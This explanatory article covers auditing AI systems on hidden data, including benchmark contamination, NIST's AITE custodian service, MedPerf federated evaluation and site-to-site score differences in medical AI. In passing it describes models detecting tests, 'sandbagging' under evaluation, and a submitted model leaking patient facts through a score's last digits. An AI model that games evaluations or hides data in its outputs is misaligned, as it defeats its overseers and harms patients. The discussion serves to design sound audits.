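# Auditing AI systems on data the auditor cannot see

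## Who is kept from seeing what in an AI audit, and why?

An AI audit is a test of an AI system by a person or organization independent of the company that built it. In the simplest form, the auditor runs the system on examples with known answers and reports how many it gets wrong. The auditor needs access to both the system and the examples, but the people who hold them often have good reasons not to share them.

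Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a tumour-detection model works. The manufacturer has tested the model on scans from a few hospitals, with good results. The regulator worries that the model could score differently at other hospitals, where the scanners, the patients and the way radiologists label scans are different. Researchers call these differences site heterogeneity, where a site is one institution that runs a test on its own data. The regulator could collect scans from the other hospitals and run the model on them, but the hospitals may not release the scans, and the manufacturer does not want copies of its model on computers it does not control.

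The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, raised much of this problem in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for outside views. The FDA wrote that many AI devices are tested mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Performance can decline when patients, clinical practice or hospital infrastructure change. The agency asked what data people use to monitor devices after sale, what barriers they meet and how they protect patient privacy, but it did not propose a rule.

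### The parties and their secrets

Such a test involves three parties. The auditor tests the system and reports on it. The model owner is the company or group that built and controls the system. The data holder is whoever keeps the test data, such as a hospital, a company, or the author of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). In the tumour case, three separate bodies fill these roles, but one body can fill two of them.

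Between them they may have four things to hide.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so stealing the weights is effectively stealing the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, write that training the most advanced commercial models costs tens of millions of dollars, and that a growing number of statements tie the security of weights to national security.

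The test data are the scans, records or questions on which the model has to perform.

The test code sends the questions to the model and scores the answers. Model owners have secret code too, because the program that runs a model can reveal how its designers built it.

The training data are the text, images or records from which the model learned.

Even a fair test can fail if its code is disclosed, because the owner can tailor the system to it. Bucknall and colleagues give the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. Software in certain Volkswagen cars detected the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, which closely tracked the published test procedure. Outside the test, the emission controls underperformed. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and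 controls the system throughout. Knowing the scoring rule can be enough to game a test. If the auditor counts only the share of tumours found, for example, the owner can set the model to flag nearly every scan. AI researchers use the term "sandbagging" for a model's deliberately performing worse, or differently, under test.

Who must not see what depends on the kind of data.

| Data used in the test | Who holds them | Who may not see them | Who may not see the weights |
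|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | The hospital | Auditor and model owner | Hospital and, usually, auditor |
| A secret benchmark | The auditor or the benchmark's author | Model owner | Auditor and benchmark's author |
| Hazardous test questions | The auditor, often a government body | Model owner and anyone else without permission | Auditor |
| A developer's own training data | The model owner | Auditor | Usually the auditor |

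Strictly speaking, only hospital records and a developer's training data are data the auditor cannot see. With a secret benchmark or hazardous questions, the auditor usually has the data and needs to keep them from the model owner. Most trials with AI companies have worked on this second problem, aiming for double-blind evaluation, in which the model owner cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights. A successful trial still leaves part of the regulator's problem unsolved, because the regulator has to rely on scans and diagnoses it has never seen, whereas an auditor with its own benchmark can read the questions and judge their quality.

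### Why data holders keep data back

Hospitals withhold patient records from auditors mainly because of privacy law. Under the HIPAA rules in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union, a hospital needs a specific legal ground to share identifiable patient records with an outsider. A hospital that sends out a copy may also be liable for a leak it could not have prevented. Even a published score can reveal something about a patient if it covers a small group, so some systems add a measured amount of noise to their results, a technique called differential privacy.

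Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why AI developers guard training data. Good datasets are expensive to assemble, especially those that record human judgements, and rivals would like to have them. Some contain users' posts from the owner's other services, which the GDPR may prevent the owner from sharing. Some contain private or harmful material. An owner may also prefer that nobody can check whose copyrighted work it used. An auditor has no reason to respect this last motive, but it is hard to distinguish from the others from outside the company.

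The auditor needs the training data even when it is auditing only the model. Bucknall and colleagues recall a well-known demonstration in which GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in documents. The drawing looks less striking as evidence of general ability once one learns that people have posted collections of animals drawn in TikZ on the web, because the training data could have included them.

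Hazardous test questions are secret because they could help someone cause harm. For example, a test of whether a model can help with a serious cyberattack may contain information that would help an attacker.

The main reason for keeping ordinary benchmarks secret is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Researchers have tried to measure contamination by looking for traces of it in existing models and by deliberately contaminating new ones.

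In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that 31 models, now several generations old, had been trained on two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Each collection has a training part, which developers may train models on, and a test part, which they should not. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each collection three times, then measured how much better each model predicted the original wording than the new versions. In their worked example, a model correctly completes 38.47% of short stretches of the original text and 21.52% of the reworded text, a relative drop of 44%. A larger drop on the training part than on the test part suggests that the model was trained on the training part.

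By this measure, about half of the models may have used the benchmarks' *training* questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for leakage in roughly half of the models without mentioning which part leaked. The evidence for test questions was weaker. The most striking case was Qwen-1.8B, a small model that correctly completed every sampled stretch of text in 223 GSM8K training problems, 67 MATH training problems and 25 MATH test problems. The method can also miss leaks, because the difference between training and test questions disappears if a model trained equally on both. Exact matching fails if the developer reformatted the text. Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set but did poorly on the matching check, because it wrote "The answer is" where the original has a row of hash marks.

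Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch so that they did not have to guess how much test data each had seen. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights, and their training text contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. Models trained on up to 10 copies solved hardly more problems than clean models, which were trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to the near-zero level of clean models. The models had memorised solutions and had learned no mathematics that carried over to the altered problems.

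A single copy let almost all the models predict the text of the reference solutions better than unlimited training on clean text would have, based on extrapolating the fitted curve. It did not affect the number of problems solved.

It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial models, because the study used only tiny models and one benchmark. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 2% of the largest model's training data. An accidental leak would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text diluted the effect. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The threshold of 100 copies should not be assumed to hold for large systems, but the collapse in scores on reworded problems is a good reason to distrust a high score on a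 public test.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives more direct evidence for recent commercial models. The benchmark asks a model to fix real bugs in software from public code repositories. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Models trained on a problem were also more likely to solve it. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise* describes OpenAI re-examining that one too. Leading models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months.

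### Secrecy on both sides

If publishing a test would spoil it, the auditor needs to keep it secret too. Bucknall and colleagues start from this point and argue that outside evaluation of privately owned AI systems cannot work well unless both the auditor and the system's owner can keep their secrets.

They state the problem in terms of sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information the model owner wants to keep from the auditor, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information the auditor needs from the owner. If the two overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> be the same two sets with the roles exchanged. The problem is mutual when both overlaps exist:

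*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

"Information" here includes access to a model and assurances about what the other side is doing. This broad meaning matters for the second overlap. A model owner wants to be sure that the auditor stays within the agreed limits and safeguards whatever access it has received. The easiest way to be sure is to watch the auditor work, but this also shows the owner the test questions, which it has no real need to read.

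Auditors mostly test a model through its owner's API, which sends their questions to the owner's computers and returns the answers, so the owner can read every question. Some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no record, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish that auditors get this promise, or that anyone could verify it. To avoid exposing their fully private test set, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" one.

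An auditor using an API also cannot be sure which model is answering. The owner could provide a cautious version for the audit and sell a more permissive one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing else about it. A stronger constraint would be a commitment, which is a published code that fixes a secret value, such as a set of weights, so that the owner cannot change it later.

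The auditor can instead receive the model's weights and run the test on its own computers, which keeps the questions secret but exposes the model. Trask and colleagues, many of them at Google, write that evaluators who get such access tend to have close ties to the model's owner, often as employees. The researchers know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

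Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for better audits protected only the model owner. A 2023 design by Trask and others requires the owner to read and approve all the audit code. Two 2024 schemes, one by South and colleagues and one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, use cryptography to protect the model but assume that the owner can see the whole audit. Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024 that auditors get deeper access while the model stays on the developer's machines. The exception was a small 2024 prototype by Trask and others that also protected the auditor's questions, although it disclosed the model's architecture to the auditor. The finding rests on a handful of papers discussed in a position paper, not on a systematic survey. An obvious explanation for the pattern is that audits are mostly voluntary, so owners can refuse terms they dislike.

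Auditors may need oversight too, because outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't see. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for auditors, or that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. The problem has come up in practice with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding those errors themselves.

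Another objection is that secrecy makes tests worse, because the owner knows the model best. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditor find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the auditor's method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the auditor could get much of the same benefit from fuller access and more information, and that independence may be worth some duplicated effort.

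### The trusted custodian

The simplest solution is for both sides to give their secrets to a neutral custodian, which runs the test and publishes the score. This needs no new technology.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, announced such a service on 27 July, with testing due to begin in August (NIST 2026). In its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST runs every model on the same hidden data with the same scoring, so a provider can see how its model compares with others and be confident that none of them trained on the test data.

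AITE opened with three tasks, all of which combine images and text:

- Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. The model receives part of a measurement chart and gives the probabilities that it shows one dot, two dots or none. There are 641 trials.
- In the genome task, described in NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the model looks at a picture of DNA sequencing data and decides whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct. There are 10,000 pictures, chosen from difficult regions of the genome.
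- For NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), the model gets three frames from a scripted video and answers yes or no to whether they show a public safety event. There are 3,000 sets of frames.

Participation in NIST's evaluation is voluntary, but every participant must accept an agreement. In the rules in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is sensitive but not classified. According to the *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results for all submitted systems on the website with the submitters' names, which makes it harder for a company to publish only its best score. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

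The programme is very small so far. As of August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered one system, listed as "Example Model 1". Its average error rate on the genome task was 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin. On the public safety task its cost was 0.07, where lower is better and 1 is the best achievable without looking at the pictures. In its road map (2026), NIST foresees hundreds of tasks and full automation, but in the first of four phases it will admit only "a very limited number" of additional tests and models. Models wait in a queue, and NIST chooses the early datasets partly for ease of adding them.

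NIST's own record shows that a testing programme can grow. By 2019, its long-running face recognition programme had tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers for differences between demographic groups, using more than 18 million images. But even this mature programme, with its narrow task, limits submissions. Several tracks allow each participant only one every four calendar months, and AI companies now release models more often than that.

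Trusting the custodian is the harder problem. It holds everyone's secrets in one place, so a single break-in or dishonest employee could expose all of them. NIST's road map still lists security good enough for controlled unclassified data as a goal for the finished programme. A custodian's funding can also compromise it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them. Anyone comparing OpenAI's score on the other 250 with a rival's has to trust that OpenAI did not take advantage of its access.

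A custodian may be no help to the regulator with the tumour model, because the scans would still have to leave the hospital. If the law stops the hospital from giving them to the regulator, it may well stop the hospital from giving them to anyone else.

### Testing without a custodian

Three families of methods try to get the same score without putting everything in one party's hands.

In federated evaluation, several sites receive the model, test it on their own data, and return only the scores. The model is usually sent in a container, a self-contained software package that runs the same way on different computers. Hospitals already use this method through a platform called MedPerf.

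A secure enclave is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, whose memory is encrypted so that the computer's operator cannot read it. Before sending anything in, each party can check an attestation, which is a hardware-signed report of the software the enclave is running. In 2026, Trask and colleagues used this arrangement to test one of Google's Gemini models on a private benchmark.

An enclave requires trust in the chip's maker, whereas cryptographic methods rely on mathematics. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, for example that a particular model earned a particular score, without revealing anything else.

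## How can a model be tested at hospitals that keep their records?

With federated evaluation, the regulator could test the tumour-detection model while the scans stay in the hospitals. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source platform for running such tests on medical AI. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, developed the platform with contributors from more than 20 companies, 20 academic institutions and nine hospitals.

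### The server, the client and the containers

The MedPerf server coordinates the test. It records who is taking part, which datasets and models belong to which benchmark, where to download each piece of software and how to verify it, and what score each model got on each dataset. It stores no patient data or code. The models are kept in online container registries such as DockerHub, so someone who broke into the server would find their addresses but not the models.

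The client is a program that the hospital installs on its own computer. It downloads the containers, checks that they are the registered ones, runs them, and uploads the results if the hospital agrees.

The containers do the actual work, and there are three types:

- The data preparation container has three functions. "Prepare" converts the hospital's files into the format the models expect. "Sanity check" looks for corrupted or anomalous data. "Statistics" computes a summary of the prepared dataset.
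- The model container has one function, "infer", which reads the prepared data and writes out predictions, such as the outline of a tumour on each scan.
- The metrics container also has one function, "evaluate". It compares the predictions with the hospital's labels and writes the scores to a results file.

The model owner's container only makes predictions. A separate program, the same for every model in the benchmark, scores them, so the owner doesn't score its own model.

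### One benchmark from start to finish

If the regulator used MedPerf for the tumour model, it would first set up a benchmark committee. The committee defines the clinical task, which patients to include, how clinicians should label the scans and which metrics to compute. It also supplies public or synthetic sample data and a working example of each container, including a reference model. A MedPerf administrator has to approve the benchmark before other users can see it.

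The manufacturer then packs its model into a container, using the reference model as a template, and asks to join. The client runs the benchmark with the new model to check that they are compatible, and the committee then accepts or rejects the model.

Meanwhile, each hospital selects and labels its scans and runs the data preparation container on them. RANO's *Running Evaluation (Web User Interface)*, the instructions for hospitals in a real brain-tumour study, describes the next steps. RANO is an international group that develops standards for assessing brain tumours. The client computes some statistics on the prepared dataset and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It shows both to the hospital and requests permission to upload them.

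The hospital then requests to join the benchmark, which starts a compatibility test. The client runs the reference model on the hospital's data, which takes five to six minutes per record, or about ten hours for 50 patients with two scans each. The hospital reviews the result and confirms that it wants to send it. Under MedPerf's general rules, the benchmark committee must also approve the dataset.

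The hospital can now run the other models one after another, which takes about another 33 hours in RANO's example. Nobody has to watch the run, but closing the terminal window cancels it. When it has finished, a staff member clicks "Submit" beside each model and confirms each upload. The server collects the scores from all the hospitals, and the committee's policy determines who can see them.

Spyridon Bakas, one of the project's leaders, said at the 2023 launch that MedPerf could evaluate several models "in hours instead of months", as quoted in Dana-Farber's *Bridging the Gap Between Medical AI Research and Real-World Clinical Impact*. He was talking about tests "through the same collaborators", for which the claim is plausible, although computing could add a day or two. A hospital new to the platform first has to get legal approval and find clinicians to label its scans, and MedPerf can't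 do much to speed up the labelling.

### What leaves the hospital

In this procedure, the hospital sends out four things:

- the hash of its prepared dataset
- the summary statistics
- the results of the compatibility test
- the scores of each model.

The server also records who has run which steps. The scans, the labels and the predictions for individual patients stay at the hospitals.

Data can also leave the hospital by a less controlled route, the software's log files. If the software fails, RANO asks the hospital to email these files to an engineer at MLCommons. Logs normally contain technical messages, but a badly written program can copy some of the data it processes into them, so the hospital should read the files before sending them.

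Hospitals also use federated methods to train models, which exposes much more than testing does. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back the changes to the weights. A coordinator combines the changes from all the hospitals, sends out the new model, and repeats the process for many rounds. Because training adjusts the weights to fit the patients' records, a recipient can sometimes recover information about those records from the changes. The earlier design paper, *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021), noted that defences against such leaks were still being researched and were slowing the adoption of federated training.

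Testing a model sends far less data out of a hospital than training it does. If a hypothetical model has 30 million weights, a hospital sends up to 30 million numbers in every round of training. For a test, it might send ten numbers once, each an average over a hundred scans, and that is far too little to reconstruct a scan from. Karargyris and colleagues put the difference at "orders of magnitude". They add that a test needs no network connection while it runs, which makes it easier to establish exactly what data left the hospital.

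The argument depends on the results file being small. A metrics container that reported separate scores for each patient or very small group would reveal more.

### Where an auditor fits in

MedPerf divides the work between four roles. Its "data owner" is the data holder.

| Role | Main tasks | In the tumour case |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark committee | Defines the test, recruits participants, approves models and datasets, controls access to the combined results | The regulator, or an auditor working for it |
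| Data owner | Labels and prepares the data, runs the models, approves each upload | Each hospital |
| Model owner | Packs and registers the model, sees its results | The manufacturer |
| Platform provider | Runs the server, manages accounts, coordinates the work | MLCommons |

An independent auditor would sit on the benchmark committee, which decides what the test measures and who sees the results. Neither the auditor nor the manufacturer would see the scans. The hospital would see the scans, the scores and the model.

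MedPerf doesn't guarantee that the committee is independent. Karargyris and colleagues expect some committees to include model owners who want their own model evaluated, and they allow one organisation to fill several roles. One organisation did so in the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours on scans. According to a planning page on the project's wiki, *FeTS Challenge Task 2 Workflows* (2022), the German Cancer Research Center was both benchmark owner and model owner, and competitors submitted their containers to it. Hospitals were the data owners, and MLCommons staff were the administrators. This is sensible for a competition, but a regulator should keep the manufacturer off the committee.

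### The hospital can copy the model

The hospital needs a copy of the model to run it, and a dishonest employee or an intruder could steal the weights. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that sending models to the sites creates a risk, and in 2023 they listed model protection as still in development. Theft could also harm patients elsewhere, because an attacker with the weights can try to reconstruct some of the model's training data.

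A university group that plans to publish its tumour model anyway has little to lose by sending the weights to 30 hospitals, but a company with an expensive commercial model is unlikely to do so.

A company that wants to protect its model's weights can keep the model on its own servers and submit a container that passes each record to it through an API. Karargyris and colleagues discuss this option for models such as GPT-4. The records then leave the hospital, however, which federated evaluation was supposed to avoid. The researchers point to commercial services that guarantee compliance with HIPAA or the GDPR. This may satisfy a hospital that already uses such a service, but not one that refuses to let any records out.

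In August, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a newer option, running MedPerf inside secure enclaves (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*).

### The model can try to carry data out

A hospital that tests a submitted model is running an outsider's code with access to patient records. That code could have been written to send the records to its author.

The 2021 design by Karargyris and colleagues gives new code no network access and only restricted access to the hospital's files. The hospital's system administrator must approve every run and upload, and the client logs transactions for later audits. Because the containers follow common standards, the hospital's IT department can inspect them with its usual security tools. The scoring code is shared between benchmarks and well vetted, so a malicious author can't simply have the scans written into the results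 file.

Blocking the network is probably the most important of these measures, and other platforms do it too. According to its *Runtime Environment* documentation, Grand Challenge, a website that runs medical imaging algorithms, blocks containers' network access to prevent them from removing private data. The website also runs each container on one case at a time.

Human approval of results would catch a file that was suspiciously large or full of patients' names, but it could miss information hidden in an ordinary score. A model could be designed to get certain cases wrong so that the last digits of its score encoded something about a patient, and nobody approving a score of 0.8731 would notice. This method could leak only a few digits per run, so it is a poor way to steal records, but it could reveal a single fact about a known patient.

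### The auditor has to trust the hospital

The hospital chooses the scans, labels them, runs the test on its own computer and decides whether to upload the result. It could leave out difficult cases before registering its dataset, or withhold a score it didn't like. The committee would at least see that a score was missing, because the server records which datasets and models belong to the benchmark.

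The hash can show that a dataset is the one the hospital registered, but not that the scans are representative or that the labels are right. It also doesn't stop a hospital from altering the client or the results file. Karargyris and colleagues say future versions would support "execution integrity" for the client, meaning evidence that the software ran as intended.

Most hospitals have no obvious reason to falsify a model's score. The exceptions are hospitals that helped develop the model, or that have already bought it and want to justify the purchase.

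Honest mistakes are a more common worry, and they are hard to find remotely. Early users of MedPerf complained that it gave so little information about datasets that benchmark administrators had to inspect each pairing of model and dataset by hand before approving it. They also said that sparse error logs slowed debugging. The developers were working on these problems in 2023, but some of the difficulty will remain as long as the person debugging a program isn't allowed to see the data it runs on.

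### Earlier competitions that sent models to data

The idea of moving the model instead of the data predates MedPerf. It developed in scientific competitions, where it was called "model to data". Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*, review five such competitions run by DREAM, a community that had completed more than 50 biomedical challenges over the previous decade. They wanted to avoid what they call the "self-assessment trap", in which researchers test their own algorithms. Competitors normally downloaded the test data and uploaded their answers, but when the data were too large or too sensitive to share, they had to upload the model instead.

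The best known of the five was the Digital Mammography challenge of 2016 and 2017, in which competitors tried to predict from a screening mammogram whether a woman would be diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US healthcare provider, contributed 144,231 examinations of 85,580 women, and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden contributed 166,578 examinations of 68,008 women. More than 1,100 people in 126 teams from 44 countries took part. Ellrott and colleagues count 310 models from 57 teams, and 31 teams submitted a model for the final test.

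No single model beat the American radiologists, who had caught 85.9% of the cancers. When the organisers set the best image-only model to catch the same share, it raised false alarms on 31.5% of the examinations without cancer. The top 20 models ranked in almost the same order on the Swedish data as on the American data.

The organisers faced some of the same risks as MedPerf. They let competitors train models on part of the hidden data, so a model could memorise images or write them to its log. They limited the size of the logs and checked what they returned to the teams. To stop teams from tuning their models to the test by trial and error, they scored at most nine submissions per team during the practice phase.

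In the DREAM challenge, however, the two institutions gave the organisers de-identified copies of the images, which the organisers kept behind a firewall in a commercial cloud. The organisers were therefore custodians, as NIST is now, and could run every model themselves instead of trusting a hospital to do it. MedPerf needs no central copy, but it depends on trusting the hospitals to run the models.

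### What the platforms are used for now

MedPerf's largest projects have been in brain-tumour research. In the 2022 FeTS challenge, it ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. MLCommons reported that by August 2024, 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

That study first used federated training to build a model from 10,208 scans at 53 sites. It then used MedPerf to test AI models on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe, according to MLCommons. Evan Calabrese, who leads the study, set up the test through MedPerf's new web interface and supplied the data preparation script, the metrics script and the model. Calabrese was pleased that the sites could work in their own time without live technical support. Federated evaluation therefore seems practical for hospitals without specialist programmers. The research group was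 testing its own model, so this wasn't an independent audit, though testing on outside patients is good scientific practice and a stricter test than most models get.

The Swedish platform VAI-B, which tests commercial systems for reading mammograms, comes closer to one. Cossío, Schurz and colleagues (2023), in *VAI-B*, explain that most hospitals lack the computers to test such systems themselves. Many vendors offer their product as a web service, and a hospital that used it for a test would be giving the vendor its patients' images. VAI-B's solution is a compromise between federated evaluation and a custodian:

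1. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute choose the patients, using hospital records and the national breast cancer register, and send each hospital a list.
2. The hospital replaces the patients' identities with codes and sends the images to a private cloud.
3. The vendors, who have already installed their systems there, lose access before processing starts.
4. The systems score the images, and the images and scores go to the Karolinska Institute for analysis.

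The researchers test the vendors' systems without seeing inside them, and the vendors never see the images. Unlike an auditor using MedPerf, the researchers have the test data. They also depend less on each hospital's honesty, because they pick the patients and take the diagnoses from the register. However, the images leave the hospital. Cossío and colleagues note that the cloud is in Germany, which could make it legally difficult for hospitals in some other countries to join, especially outside Europe.

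The pilot used systems from three vendors to process 105,706 examinations from three Swedish regions. By the end of 2024, VAI-B had evaluated systems from four vendors on data from five regions, and smaller sister platforms existed for pathology and stroke, according to *Incubator for national platforms for systematic validation of AI in diagnostic imaging* (2025), a project summary from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the work.

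VAI-B has since produced results that buyers of these systems could use. Each system scores an examination for signs of cancer, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which it treats an examination as suspicious. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a hospital chooses that threshold using images unlike its own. When they set it on images from Philips machines and applied it to images from GE machines, the three systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers than with the right threshold. The opposite mistake increased false alarms by 63% to 442%.

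The researchers could compare machines, age groups and types of cancer because they had every score in one database, along with the patients' details and diagnoses. On MedPerf, an auditor who thought of a new question after the test would usually have to write a new metrics container and ask every hospital to run it.

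## What happens when results differ from one site to another?

Once every hospital has uploaded its scores, the regulator will probably find that they differ. Without seeing the scans, it has to decide how well the tumour model works overall, whether a low score at one hospital is due to the model, and what to expect at a hospital that took no part in the test.

### FeTS: 41 models at 32 institutions

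The 2022 FeTS challenge, which ran on MedPerf, shows how much results can differ between sites. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid et al., 2025) reports the results. One part of the challenge was a contest in federated training. In the other, hospitals tested finished models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Five teams entered new models, and the organisers added 36 from BraTS 2021, an earlier competition that had used the same public training images.

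The test set contained 2,625 cases, more than four times as many as the BraTS 2021 test set. Twenty-four of the 32 institutions had contributed no training data. Neither the competitors nor the organisers of this part could see the hospitals' scans during the contest.

Each model marked three regions: the part of the tumour that lights up after an injection of contrast agent, the tumour core, and the whole tumour including the swelling around it. The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the model's region with the one an expert marked:

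Dice = 2 |*Y* ∩ *Ŷ*| / (|*Y*| + |*Ŷ*|)

Here *Y* is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that the expert marked and *Ŷ* is the set that the model marked. If each marks 1,000 voxels and 900 are in both sets, the Dice score is 1,800/2,000, or 0.9. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap. The organisers also measured the distance between the two outlines, because a model can get a high Dice score and still draw part of its outline far from the expert's.

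Most models did well at most institutions. The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most of them. For comparison, human experts who outline the same tumours agree with each other at a Dice score of about 0.83, averaged over the three regions.

The leading models scored nearly the same as one another at any one institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing among them would therefore learn less from their ranking than from a test on its own patients. Scores dropped noticeably at several institutions, mostly for the tumour core and the contrast-enhancing part. Zenk and colleagues call the drops in the average "moderate", but some cases failed badly, even at institutions with good median scores. Failures occurred both at institutions that had supplied other patients' data for training and at institutions that had not.

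The organisers could look at some failures because they held part of the test set centrally. The top-ranked model had marked bright patches caused by a different disease as swelling around the tumour. It had also missed small bright spots separate from the main tumour.

Only one of the five new entries was designed to adapt to each hospital's images, and it finished ninth of the 41. One entry is too few to show whether such adaptation helps.

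Setting up the software at all the sites took several weeks, and the organisers diagnosed faults through log files, emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the usual container software, so the organisers converted every container to another format. Even then, five institutions could run only some of the models, mainly because older BraTS entries did not work with their graphics processors (GPUs). The organisers left four institutions out of the ranking for this reason. Computing time was a smaller problem. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a single GPU, or about 75 seconds per model per patient.

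Zenk and colleagues could identify which institutions had low scores, but mostly could not explain why. The hospitals had supplied little information about their patients and scanners, and privacy rules often prevented them from releasing individual images or predictions.

### Five reasons for a low score

A low score at one hospital can have at least five causes.

**Patient mix.** Some patients are harder to assess than others. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (Slachta, Halaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that a brain-tumour model called HD-GLIO had a Dice score of 0.86 for contrast-enhancing tumours larger than one cubic centimetre and 0.40 for smaller ones. If a tenth of a hospital's tumours were small, the model would average 0.81 there. At a hospital where four-tenths were small, it would average 0.68, even though it would handle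 any particular tumour the same way at both. Accuracy can also vary with age. All three mammography systems that Schurz and colleagues tested in Sweden were more accurate for women over 70 than for women in their forties.

Scanners from different manufacturers produce different-looking images, and a software update can change the images from a single scanner. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK screening programme where an AI system, set to the vendor's recommended threshold, recalled 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines.

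**Labelling.** Hospitals can make mistakes in their labels, and reviewers found major errors in about a tenth of the FeTS cases they could inspect. Even careful hospitals can follow different labelling rules. In breast screening, the rules set how long after a mammogram a diagnosis still counts as a cancer that the reader should have found. Schurz and colleagues applied four time limits to the same radiologists' decisions. The radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 93% with a limit of 12 months, 73% with 24 months, 54% with 36 months and 33% with 48 months.

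Software faults can make results differ between sites. A container can crash, or run and produce nonsense. For example, if a hospital's preparation script mixed up two types of MRI scan, every prediction there could be wrong.

**Real model failure.** The images are sound, the labels are right, the software works, and the model still gets the answer wrong.

These causes overlap. For the patient, a model that works on one make of scanner but not on another has failed. The auditor needs to separate the causes mainly because they have different remedies. A hospital can correct its labels and an engineer can repair a container, but a real failure may mean that the owner has to retrain the model or that the regulator should restrict where hospitals use it.

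### A scanner that one model read badly

A recent Swiss study shows what it takes to narrow down why results differ between sites. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system, iCAD's ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from six sites in one screening programme, which used three kinds of machine. The system gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. The researchers first found that 23 was the single threshold that best balanced missed cancers against false alarms across all the machines.

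| Machine | Cancers | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI sensitivity, shared threshold | AI sensitivity, machine's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 83.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| Philips | 35 | 94.3% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| GE | 21 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

With the shared threshold, the AI system found 83.8% of the cancers overall, which hides the poor result on the Philips machine. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared), was only a few points lower on the Philips machine (80.5%) than on the other two (about 84%), because the system gave Philips images such low scores that it also raised very few false alarms.

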